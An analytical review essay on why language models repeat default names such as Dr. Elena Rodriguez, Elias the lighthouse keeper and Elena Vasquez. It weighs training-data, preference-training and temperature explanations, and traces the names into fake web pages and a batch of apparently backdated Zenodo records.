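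The main problem with this explanation is the size of the effect. If finetuning left the name's probability unchanged, the four base models would have to name experts Rodriguez about half the time on average. Claude models have favored other names that strongly, but nobody has published the equivalent figures for these four models.

A weaker preference might be enough if finetuning strengthened it slightly. Suppose a base model picks Rodriguez for 10% of its experts, and the 200 documents that name her raise this to 20%. Treating the full name as a single token, CDD would increase her share to about 36%. If half of the remaining probability belonged to names below the cutoff, her share would be about 53%. That would match the observed output rate if nearly every sample named an expert. These numbers are only illustrative, but CDD could turn a modest preference into a high output rate in this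 way.

The search may also have missed some documents. One baking sample has the byline "Elena Rodriguez, Registered Pastry Chef", without "Dr.", and the paper doesn't give the exact search term. If the term included "Dr.", the search would have missed every chef and cookery teacher named Elena Rodriguez, and baking is the subject where experts are least likely to have doctorates. Castelletti's 98.9% in the concrete corpus doesn't rule this out, because she is a doctor in the key facts.

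Brzozowski and Chung later measured how often newer Claude models use the name, but they didn't test Gemma, Llama, Qwen or the Claude 3.5 models that may have written the corpora. Their results suggest searching the baking drafts for Elena Vasquez, a name that Claude Sonnet 4 uses much more often than Elena Rodriguez. If Claude Sonnet 4 wrote those drafts, which is possible, Vasquez should be common in them. That would explain why the corpus rate for Rodriguez is so low, but not why the output rate is so high.

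Several of these possibilities would be easy to check. Searching the baking documents for "Rodriguez" alone would take minutes, as would asking the base models to complete the byline of a cake-baking handout. The most informative test would be to remove the 200 documents that name her and finetune the models again. If her output rate stayed near 49%, those documents could not be the source of the name. If it fell close to zero, the 200 documents would have had a remarkably large effect. Finetuning on the full released files would test whether they match the original training data. If Rodriguez disappeared, the original models must have learned from different documents.

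Whether the 0.5% is correct also affects how to interpret the other four corpora. Brzozowski and colleagues argue that those four are enough to show quantitatively that the models got the name from the documents. That argument is reasonable if the search of the baking corpus covered the wrong files or missed her name. But if the 0.5% is correct, an output rate of 49% can arise with almost no contribution from the corpus. The 48% for Relyvrio would then be weak evidence that the model got the name from the Relyvrio documents, even though more than half of them mention her.

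### Other recurring details

Other details besides Rodriguez recur across subjects. A Dr. Michael Chen appears in samples from several of the Relyvrio and software models. The figure 47% appears in output on Relyvrio, software and concrete, and the adjectives "unprecedented" and "groundbreaking" in output on all five subjects. Brzozowski and colleagues interpret these as further patterns that the generator tends to repeat.

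They don't report corpus rates or output rates for any of them, so the interpretation is hard to assess. Chen is the most persuasive case because neither set of key facts includes him. Human writers often use the adjectives in press releases, and a model that had learned to imitate announcements of discoveries would use them regardless of which generator wrote its training documents.

A shared percentage could easily be a coincidence. Suppose the 200 samples on each subject contained 30 different whole-number percentages, chosen at random. About 16 values would then appear in the samples for at least three of the five subjects. The figure 47% would be a sign of the generator only if it were much more frequent than other percentages in both the samples and the training documents.

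Researchers seem to have found these details by reading the output, so there may be others that nobody noticed. Counting a chosen name can likewise miss other repeated names. A measure such as the Slop Ratio, the probability that two characters drawn at random from a collection share a name, can reveal repetition without anyone choosing a name beforehand.

### Inferring a corpus's origin from model output

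The large model that read the samples also called the training data synthetic, fabricated or fictional in 6 of its 20 descriptions. It was told to work out what the finetuning had been about without seeing the training documents.

The description of one baking model mentions fabricated academic documents with the same author in incompatible fields. The description of a software model mentions one author's "dozens of fictionalized institutional roles" and suggests either a synthetic dataset or the work of a single author. In these cases, the repetition was visible in a single model's output, without any comparison of corpora.

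Other clues could have led to the same conclusion. According to its description, a Kansas model's data concerned a fictional constitutional amendment. A reader who knew that Kansas voters had rejected the real amendment could infer this from the false result, without relying on the Rodriguez persona. The samples are also confusing because a small language model can give one person contradictory jobs even if its training documents were consistent.

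A rate of 6 in 20 is also hard to interpret without a comparison. All 20 models were trained on synthetic documents, so the experiment doesn't show how often the large model would make the same judgement about a model trained on human writing. If it did so equally often, an auditor couldn't use the judgement to tell the two kinds of model apart.

Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that CDD could help trace a corpus to the model that generated it, but in this case they already had the documents and knew that they came from Claude. An auditor without that information could recover the name Elena Rodriguez from a model, but to identify the generator, they would still need to know which generators favour that name and whether the audited model would have used it without finetuning.

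## Elias the lighthouse keeper: where a default name comes from

The Allen Institute publishes the training data for OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of Elias the lighthouse keeper, another recurring character. They found his name there, but far less often than in the stories that language models write. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same search for Dr. Elena Rodriguez, because the company doesn't publish Claude's training data.

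### 20,000 stories from four models

Hamilton and Mimno tested four of the smaller current models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 that reasons before it answers. They sent each model five plain requests, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times each. The requests left the characters, setting and subject to the model.

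Another language model then picked out the characters' first names, the settings and the occupations. From these, a statistical procedure selected 11 core words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, one setting (lighthouse) and seven occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor). At least one core word appears in 88.3% of the 20,000 stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%.

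The 88.3% is high partly because Hamilton and Mimno chose words that were common in these same stories. On a Reddit forum where people post short fiction, at most 1.4% of 272,600 stories contain any of the core words, and only 50 mention an Elias. A fairer comparison would give the human stories their own list of 11 words, but the choice of words can't account for most of the gap.

The lighthouse is more common across the four models than the name "Elias". The name occurs 10,752 times per million words in Gemini's stories but only 9 times in Claude's, although Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Of the three names, Mara is the most common in GPT-5.4-Mini's stories and Elara is the most common in OLMo's.

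### Searching the training data

If models reproduced the frequencies of human writing, Elias would have to be a common name in fiction. The table shows how often the name occurs per million words in the generated stories and in several possible sources.

| Word | Stories by all four models | Stories by OLMo | OLMo's post-training stories | Fiction in OLMo's web text | Published novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
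| Elias | 2,428 | 893 | 52.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 85 | 21.7 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 6,626 | 108 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 1,959 | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in the novels, a set of 2,700 works from 2007 to 2021. The name is almost as rare in the web text used to pretrain OLMo as in the novels, with 4.0 occurrences per million words in fiction and 2.2 elsewhere.

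The post-training stories come closest, but "Elias" is still 46 times as common in the generated stories. That figure compares OLMo's training data with the output of all four models, and Gemini produced most of the mentions of Elias. In the stories OLMo generated, "Elias" is 17 times as common as in its post-training stories, "Elara" 61 times and "lighthouse" 194 times. But not every core word is more common in OLMo's output. "Conductor" occurs 7.5 times per million words in the post-training stories and 0.9 times in the ones OLMo generated.

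Hamilton and Mimno used an automatic classifier to find the stories in the post-training data. Of the 78,958 it found, 3,053 contain a core word. The share rises with each stage of training. It is 3.0% in supervised finetuning, where the model imitates example answers, 8.0% in direct preference optimization (DPO), where it learns to favour one answer in a pair over the other, and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't explain why the counts for the three stages (2,092, 548 and 370) add up to 3,010 rather than 3,053, but the difference is too small to matter.

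The rise to 10.9% in reinforcement learning seems to come from one unusual dataset, so it is doubtful evidence that OLMo learned its lighthouse stories in the later stages. Two datasets appear to supply nearly all of the reinforcement learning stories, because their counts add up almost exactly to the totals for that stage. In one, which trains the model to follow several instructions at once, 20.4% of 1,650 stories contain a core word. In the other, a general mixture, the share is 1.9% of 1,751, lower than in supervised finetuning. The data for this stage also consists mainly of requests, to which the model writes its own answers, so a lighthouse in the data isn't necessarily an example for it to imitate.

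A core word is also weak evidence of a lighthouse story, since any fan fiction with a mayor in it counts towards the 3,053. Up to 1.4% of the human stories on Reddit contain a core word, so ordinary storytelling could account for nearly half of the 3.0% in supervised finetuning.

However, 3.8% may understate how common these words were in the most relevant training stories, those answering open requests such as "write a story", which supply no characters. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, where the request or the source material supplies them. Suppose only 4,000 of the 78,958 stories answered open requests, and 2,000 of those contained a core word. Half of the relevant examples would then have one, and much of OLMo's behaviour would be imitation. Hamilton and Mimno don't report the share among open requests, although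 they did find lighthouse stories concentrated in the more generic fiction.

Most of the example answers came from other language models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's technical report, DeepSeek R1 answered the chat requests and QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, answered those with precise instructions. This would explain why the name Elara appears in OLMo's post-training data when it is almost absent from the human writing in the table. It doesn't explain where DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B got the name.

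Brzozowski and Chung collect other guesses about particular names. Laforge found "Dr. Thorne", a surname that Gemini often uses, 204 times in 26 book descriptions from a science-fiction dataset. Read suggested that Elara Voss, a recurring character in GPT's output, combines two video game characters, Elara Dorne and Lilian Voss. A resemblance like this is easy to find after the fact, and neither guess explains how a name that is rare in the training data overall became a default.

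### How preference training can magnify a small lead

A default name may come from people's preference for familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that human raters favour typical answers over equally good alternatives, and that training on their ratings makes the model's output less varied. They call the raters' preference typicality bias. Their remedy is to ask a model for several answers with their probabilities.

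Preference training usually treats a rater's choice as evidence of a hidden score, or reward, for each answer. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under the reference model, the model as it was before this training. *Verbalized Sampling* uses this probability as a measure of how typical an answer is, and writes the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

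where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. With $\alpha$ at 0, raters care only about quality.

Training looks for a new distribution $p$ that earns a high reward without moving too far from the reference model. It maximises

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a heavier penalty for moving away. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so $r(y) - \beta\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

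$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The biased part of the reward contributes a factor of $e^{\alpha \log p_{\text{ref}}(y)/\beta}$, which equals $p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. Combining the two powers gives

$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If two names make equally good stories, the quality factor cancels, and only the power $\gamma$ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose the reference model uses one name four times as often as another. When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2 and the ratio becomes 16 to 1, so the leading name's share rises from 80% to 94%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would have the same effect, but training makes the change permanent.

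A high power can also turn a slight preference for one name into a default. At a power of 10, a split of 55% to 45% between two names becomes 88% to 12%. Two models that start with slight preferences for different names could end up with different defaults, as Gemini and OLMo have.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. People tended to rate the answer that was more probable under a pretrained model as more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the model. The effect is far too strong to be chance, but the more predictable answer may also be clearer or better organised.

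We can't tell from these estimates how much the bias affects names, because Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average familiarity of the text, a single name hardly matters. Choosing a name that is four times as likely raises the average log-probability per token of a 500-token story by less than 0.003.

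There is a further problem with applying the theory to Elias. It predicts that training will magnify names that were already typical, and Elias and Elara are rare in human writing. In practice, preference training usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised finetuning, so the reference model may favour Elara because other models' stories taught it to. The raters' sense of what is familiar, however, presumably comes from human writing. The formula then has two different probabilities in it:

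$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y)\;p_{\text{human}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is four times as likely to use Elara as Sarah, while Sarah is four times as common as Elara in human writing. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ and the stories are equally good, the two ratios cancel and the names become equally likely. In this case, typicality bias would work against the default name.

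OLMo is also an awkward test of the theory because people didn't choose between the answers in its main preference data. For the reasoning version, the preferred answer in each pair came from Qwen3 32B, a fairly capable model, and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. This kind of training can still make a name more common. If the stronger model uses Elara in 20% of its stories and the weaker one in 10%, then at the optimum the name's odds against all other names would be 2.25 times as high as before with $\beta$ at 1, and about five times as high with $\beta$ at 0.5. The Allen Institute stops this training early, so the real change would probably be smaller.

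We therefore need to compare the preferred and rejected stories, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred ones, so their 8.0% doesn't show whether DPO made core words more likely. If lighthouses appear just as often in the rejected stories, DPO would probably have done little to favour them.

Reinforcement learning could magnify a lead in a different way, even if the rewards are unbiased. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model's common answers receive larger updates than its rare ones because the model generates them more often during training. Suppose 40% of a model's stories are about Elara, 10% are about Mara and the rest are bad. The Elara and Mara stories earn the same above-average reward, but Elara gets four times the total update, so her lead grows and the next update is even more unequal.

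### Diversity before and after post-training

Each of these mechanisms would narrow output at a particular stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the diversity of OLMo 3's output at each stage, using saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, converted the answers to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculated how far apart they were. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

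| Version of OLMo 3 | Supervised finetuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Hamilton and Mimno's stories came from the Think version, which lost almost all of its diversity during supervised finetuning, on examples from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The Instruct version was trained on a wider range of sources and lost less diversity at that stage, then more in DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training data largely determines when the loss happens. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the training order, because the Instruct version started from the Think version's supervised model.

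For story writing, the effective number of different answers fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both versions. The stories used a more varied vocabulary, but for similar content. An automatic judge preferred the post-trained stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, which helps explain why developers accept the loss of variety.

These results suggest that preference training isn't the main source of OLMo's repetition, but it may still have influenced which name the model uses. DPO could replace one common name with another without changing the overall diversity. The diversity measure also depends on the meaning of the whole story, and the name is a small part of that.

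Results for earlier OLMo models are less consistent. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) had models continue human-written stories from their first 20 tokens, and found that diversity fell after post-training in all five models they tested. In the two OLMo models with saved versions, DPO reduced diversity most and reinforcement learning had little effect. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) instead measured how many plausible next tokens a model has at each step of a story. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, this number fell by 42.3% during supervised finetuning and 20.5% during DPO. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it fell by 14.9% during supervised finetuning and 25.6% during DPO.

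The two studies therefore reach different conclusions about the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, probably because they measured different things. Peeperkorn and colleagues base their case against DPO mainly on how well the generated stories cover the range of human ones. The number of choices a model has at each step doesn't determine how many kinds of story it writes.

Skobelev and colleagues found that supervised finetuning could either raise or lower a model's diversity, moving it towards that of the target data. On this evidence, a model finetuned on varied human stories might become more varied, while one finetuned to imitate two other models would probably pick up their repetition.

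### Temperature and invented names

If post-training raises probabilities to a power $\gamma$, a higher temperature should reverse the change, because sampling at temperature $T$ raises them to the power $1/T$, making the combined power $\gamma/T$. With $\gamma = 5$, a lead of 4 to 1 becomes 1,024 to 1. A temperature of 2 reduces this to 32 to 1, which still gives the leading name 97% of the choices. Undoing the change completely would take a temperature of 5, at which the rest of the story would be nonsense.

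*The Paradox of Stochasticity* (2025) reports a test in which three language models produced 889 records of invented people at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. The first name was John or Jane in 68.4% of the records, and the surname was Doe or Smith in 70.4%. John and Jane were the most common first names at every temperature.

This experiment shows that the repetition was already in the models' probabilities and didn't come from a low temperature setting, because it appeared even at a temperature of 1, which leaves those probabilities unchanged. The experiment didn't test higher temperatures, so it can't show whether they help. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that changing the temperature did little to make stories more varied. But a name with a 60% share would still lose some of it at a higher temperature, so the claim in *Generative AI mode collapse* that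 preference training makes the setting useless is too strong as a general rule.

English speakers have long used "John Doe", unlike "Elias", as a placeholder in forms and examples, so a model that fills in a fictional record with it is following human custom. Typicality bias could easily strengthen this habit. Elara has no comparable history, which suggests that default names don't all have the same origin.

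### What would settle the question

As another explanation for the lighthouse, Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in OLMo's post-training stories, and so fall back on the inoffensive stories that remain. If training ruled out nine-tenths of the 78,958 stories but none of the 3,053 with core words, the share with core words would rise from about 4% to 39%. That still wouldn't explain why one harmless name appears more often than thousands of others. Hamilton and Mimno leave the idea for future work, and OLMo's preference data gives it little direct support, because the larger model's answer was preferred whatever the story contained. The larger model may avoid copyrighted characters and adult content more often, but that would need checking.

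The search also covers only one model. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that other developers probably used some of the same preference data, which could explain why their models write about lighthouses too. But Gemini produced most of the mentions of Elias, and Google hasn't published the data needed to trace the name to its source.

Later work has treated Hamilton and Mimno's search as more conclusive than it is. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call it "an end-to-end attribution of a slop pattern to its source training documents". Hamilton and Mimno showed that 3,053 documents contain at least one of 11 words, some as ordinary as "baker". They didn't show that these documents caused OLMo to write about lighthouses, and they concluded that the words' frequency in the training data can't explain their dominance.

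To test causation, researchers could remove the core stories from the post-training data, retrain OLMo and count the lighthouses in its new stories. With less compute, they could also request stories from the versions of OLMo saved after each training stage, since Hamilton and Mimno sampled only the finished model. If Elara is already the default after supervised finetuning, the likely source is the stories by DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. If she becomes the default only after DPO, researchers could compare the two Qwen models' stories to look for the source.

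## Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen: default names by model version and their spread online

Outsiders can't search Claude's training data, but they can ask each version of Claude for a name and compare the answers. Brzozowski and Chung did this for nine versions of Claude, ten of GPT and one of Gemini. The study grew out of the work on Dr. Elena Rodriguez. A web search for her turned up other invented experts with similar names, so Brzozowski and Chung measured which names the models preferred and then searched for those names online.

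Other people had already noticed some of these names. Michael Wagner wrote in 2025 that Claude kept using "Dr. Sarah Chen" in examples of professional writing. That year Max Read, who writes a newsletter on internet culture, counted 62 books on Amazon by an "Elara Voss", including poetry, word-search puzzles and a travel guide to Kraków. He found no person or fictional character with that name before 2023. VICE's *This Is the Perfect Baby Name According to AI* reported that the baby-name expert Laura Wattenberg made "Elara" her name of the year for 2025. None of these observations shows how often a particular version of a model uses these names.

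### Thirty prompts per condition

Every model received 30 prompts asking for one fictional expert. Claude, Gemini and some GPT versions also received 30 prompts asking for a pair of experts, and Claude and Gemini received another 30 asking for a trio. The single-expert prompts included requests for a marine biologist's biography, a scientist in a thriller and "just a name and field". Each prompt ran once per model.

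Claude Sonnet 4 named Elena Vasquez in 67% of its answers, the highest rate for any Claude version. Gemini 2.5 Flash named Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers. The highest rate for GPT was 23%, for Elara Voss, but the paper doesn't identify the version. Because the study covered only one version of Gemini, it can't show whether Gemini's default name changes between versions.

For Claude, the paper gives rates for every version. The table converts them to numbers of answers out of 30.

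| Claude version | Release | Elena Vasquez | Elena Rodriguez | Marcus Chen | Sarah Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
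| Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 66% and 73% for Vasquez in Sonnet 4. The 66% is 20 out of 30 rounded down, and the 73% probably comes from the trio prompts.

Thirty prompts are enough to identify a strong default but not to measure its rate precisely. If a name appears in 20 of 30 answers, its true rate on similar prompts could plausibly be between 49% and 81%. For 2 of 30, the range is about 2% to 21%, and a name that never appeared could still have a rate of nearly 10%. The drop from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 is therefore far too large to be chance. The drop from nine answers in Opus 4 to three in Opus 4.7 is much less certain, since two models with the same true rate would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

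The rates also depend heavily on the prompts. Sonnet 4.5 didn't name Marcus Chen in any of the 30 single answers, although one prompt asked for a computer scientist, but it named him 100 times out of 100 when Voss asked for a software developer in a novel. A rate of 0% on prompts about researchers therefore doesn't predict how often the name would appear in a corpus about software companies.

### From Rodriguez to Vasquez

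Elena Rodriguez, who appears in up to 56% of the documents in the five training corpora, is almost absent from these answers. Opus 4 used her name five times, and no version released after August 2025 used it. Brzozowski and Chung interpret Opus 4 as partway through a change from one default name to the next.

However, Sonnet 4 came out at the same time as Opus 4, and it used Vasquez 20 times and Rodriguez once. If one name replaced the other, it didn't happen in all of Anthropic's models at the same time. The difference between five uses of Rodriguez and one could also easily be chance.

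The test included no Claude model older than these two, so the evidence that Rodriguez was the earlier default comes from the training corpora. That evidence is fairly good, because the name is common in four of the five corpora and Claude 3.5 Haiku worked on all of them. But a name's rate in a corpus and its rate on 30 short prompts are different measurements. Sending the same prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would show whether either model preferred Rodriguez under these conditions.

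The change may have been mainly in the surname. When Voss asked Sonnet 4.5 to name "the protagonist" of a novel, 40 of the 100 answers were Elenas, with 18 different surnames. Elena Marchetti appeared nine times, Elena Voss seven times and Elena Vasquez five times. Searching these answers for "Elena Vasquez" would give a rate of 5% and miss how often the model chose the first name Elena.

### Possible reasons for the decline

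Brzozowski and Chung infer from the falling rates that the names are "actively suppressed at model release boundaries", but they cite no statement from Anthropic. They also call the decline monotonic, but the table shows a reversal in the Opus line, where the count for Vasquez goes from 9 to 5, back up to 9, then to 7 and 3.

Anthropic probably did not deliberately remove Elena Vasquez from Sonnet 4.5. If it had, it would presumably have done the same for Opus 4.5 two months later, but Opus 4.5 used her as often as Opus 4 had. Anthropic would also have had little reason to remove Marcus Chen from answers about scientists and leave him in every answer about software developers. Developers do have a motive to remove such names, however. Read predicted in 2025 that Elara Voss would almost certainly be gone by the next generation of models, because a conspicuous habit makes the product less impressive.

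Changes in training data are a simpler explanation. Each version has its own post-training, and the example answers used in it strongly affect how varied the model's output is. If Anthropic replaced a batch of examples that contained many characters named Elena Vasquez, the name would appear less often even if nobody at Anthropic had noticed it. Anthropic could also have deliberately trained its models to write more varied fiction without targeting particular names.

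The choice of names to track may exaggerate the decline as well. Brzozowski and Chung searched the answers for nine full names already known to be common, and published rates only for those. A name that became a default in a later version could go uncounted, so the table would show a decline even if the answers were as repetitive as before. This may have happened with the first name Priya. According to the paper's appendix, Priya replaces Elena in later versions of Claude, but the appendix gives no rates for it.

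A measure that covers all the names, such as the collision probability, would avoid this problem. The researchers extracted every name in the answers, so they could calculate this probability for each version. A drop from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.7 would mean that Claude's choice of names became more varied, while no change would mean that one set of default names replaced another.

### Correlated names

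When a model invents two people, the first name is already in its context when it chooses the second, so "Elena Vasquez" could make "Marcus Chen" more likely to follow. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that Claude has a preferred pair of names that appear together far more often than chance would predict.

They emphasise Claude Sonnet 4, which named both Vasquez and Chen in 23% of its 30 answers to the pair prompts. Vasquez appeared in 60% of the 30 answers and Chen in 30%. If the names were independent, both would appear in 0.60 × 0.30 = 18% of the answers, or 5.4 answers, compared with the 7 observed. At these separate rates, independent names would appear together at least seven times in about one test out of five, so Sonnet 4's answers are poor evidence of a correlation.

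The other versions provide better evidence. The table shows how many of 30 pair answers contained each name, how many contained both, and how many would be expected to contain both by chance.

| Claude version | Vasquez | Marcus Chen | Both | Both, expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 18 | 9 | 7 | 5.4 |
| Opus 4 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.1 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
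| Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All nine | 62 | 38 | 26 | 12.8 |

Across the nine versions, the names appeared together about twice as often as expected, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. In Opus 4, for instance, Chen appeared in 6 of the 11 answers with Vasquez and in only 2 of the 19 without.

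That still doesn't show that one name makes the other more likely, because the prompts differ. Suppose half of the prompts ask for realistic scientists and half for characters in science fiction. In the realistic half, a model uses Vasquez in 60% of its answers and Chen in 30%, independently, and it never uses either in science fiction. Over all the prompts, the rates are 30% and 15%, so we would expect both names in 4.5% of the answers. Both would actually appear in 9%, twice as many, although neither name influences the other.

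Repeating a single prompt several hundred times would remove this problem. Another test would be to supply one character's name and count the names the model gives the second. If "Dr. Elena Vasquez and her colleague Dr." led to Marcus Chen much more often than the same words with an unusual name, the first character's name would be affecting the second's. A developer who supplies one name when generating a synthetic corpus might therefore get a predictable second name.

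Gemini's pair, Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova, appeared together in 37% of the pair answers, but the paper doesn't give each name's separate rate on those prompts. If Thorne appeared in 93% of them, as in the single answers, and Petrova in 40%, the two would appear together in about 37% even if the model chose them independently. The 37% figure on its own therefore doesn't show that the model links the two names.

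Opus 4 answered the trio prompts with Vasquez, Chen and a woman named Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo in 20% of its answers, and Sonnet 4 never did. The GPT versions that received the pair prompts did not consistently pair Elara Voss with any one name. These results suggest that models differ in how they combine names as well as in which names they prefer, though each rate comes from only 30 answers.

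### Default names on the web

In March 2026 Brzozowski and Chung collected Google results for the names. For Claude's couple, 460 of the 515 results (89%) contained both names in the title or summary. The figure was 62% for Thorne and Petrova, and 100% for Elara Voss. These percentages don't measure how common the names are online, because the searches were for the names themselves and pages without them would rarely appear. Every query for Elara Voss contained her name.

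A Spanish-language site about volcanoes describes a Dr. Elena Vasquez who spent three months on the rim of Nyiragongo and a Dr. Marcus Chen who is a veteran of eleven eruptions. The staff page of a therapy clinic lists another Elena Vasquez, and its portraits load directly from a stock-photo site. An author with 88 books on Amazon uses the couple as recurring heroes. Many real people have these names, so the evidence in each case is that Brzozowski and Chung found nobody with the same name, profession and employer.

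Journalists have found further examples. In *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*, Maiberg (2026) describes a company that advertised medical research by humans and named Elena Vasquez as its founder. The company removed her after he reported that its work was AI-generated. A false rumour on Facebook about Alex Pretti, whom US Border Patrol agents killed in January 2026, quoted an "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez" who doesn't exist. Elias the lighthouse keeper also appears in self-published books as Elias Thorne, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*.

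Some pages contain one of these names even though their owners never used a language model. A template for customer testimonials on the Framer marketplace, where web designers share components, includes Elena Vasquez as a sample reviewer. Anyone who builds a site from it and forgets to replace the sample text publishes her name again. The number of web pages with a name can therefore be much higher than the number of times a model chose it.

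Brzozowski and Chung suggest using the names to work out which model wrote a page. Maiberg says, for example, that a paper by Elena Vasquez probably came from Claude Sonnet 4. The rates on the single prompts don't support such a specific conclusion. If all nine Claude versions had written equal numbers of expert profiles, Sonnet 4 would have written 20 of every 64 profiles that named her, or 31%. To identify the version, we would also need to know how much people used each one.

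A default name doesn't reliably identify even the family of models that produced it. In Voss's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the surname Voss to 40 of 100 spaceship pilots and named three protagonists Elara Voss, GPT's supposed default. He started the test partly because Claude kept producing his surname. Read cites reports of the same group of names in GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Grok.

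### The Zenodo records

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, runs an open research repository called Zenodo. Anyone with a free account can upload a paper there and receive a DOI, a permanent identifier that library catalogues and citation databases recognise. The organisation DataCite registers these DOIs.

Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journal titles, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, and found 1,661 records. Six were real papers from a journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 had DOIs from Zenodo and no link to a publisher's version. Neither journal title has an entry in Crossref, the main register of journal articles. Websites with these titles exist and publish PDFs, but their DOIs don't work, and they use a serial number that belongs to a real Chinese journal.

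The records give publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but DataCite registered 99% of them in March and April 2026. Brzozowski and Chung call this proof of deliberate backdating. Such a gap is normal when a researcher uploads an old paper to Zenodo, but it is suspicious when the paper supposedly appeared in a journal with no verifiable record of publishing anything. The rise in uploads, from one or two a month in 2025 to 991 in March 2026 and 666 in April, also suggests backdating.

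Those two months add up to 1,657, two more than the stated total even before counting the earlier uploads. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it is too small to affect the conclusion that someone uploaded the records in bulk.

La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores "fantasmas" de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026), one of the newspaper reports on the study, describes 1,655 records with apparently fictitious authors, but their connection to default names is weaker than that total suggests. Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author and appears on only 77 records (4.7%). Liam Chen follows with 74 and Sofia Jensen with 48, and neither name was a default in the tests. The case against the remaining records depends on the journals and dates.

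Brzozowski and Chung consider it significant that Vasquez came first in a search that didn't include her name. But they had picked the two journal titles because both appeared in records they had already found by searching for default names, so the collection was more likely to contain her.

A model also may not have chosen her name separately for each of her 77 papers. Eight Italian-sounding names appear on exactly 17 papers each. If a model had drawn those eight names independently and with equal probability, the chance of a perfect tie would be less than one in a million. More likely, a script went through a fixed list of authors, or all eight people share the same 17 papers. A model could have suggested Elena Vasquez once, when somebody made the list, and the script could have copied the name from it.

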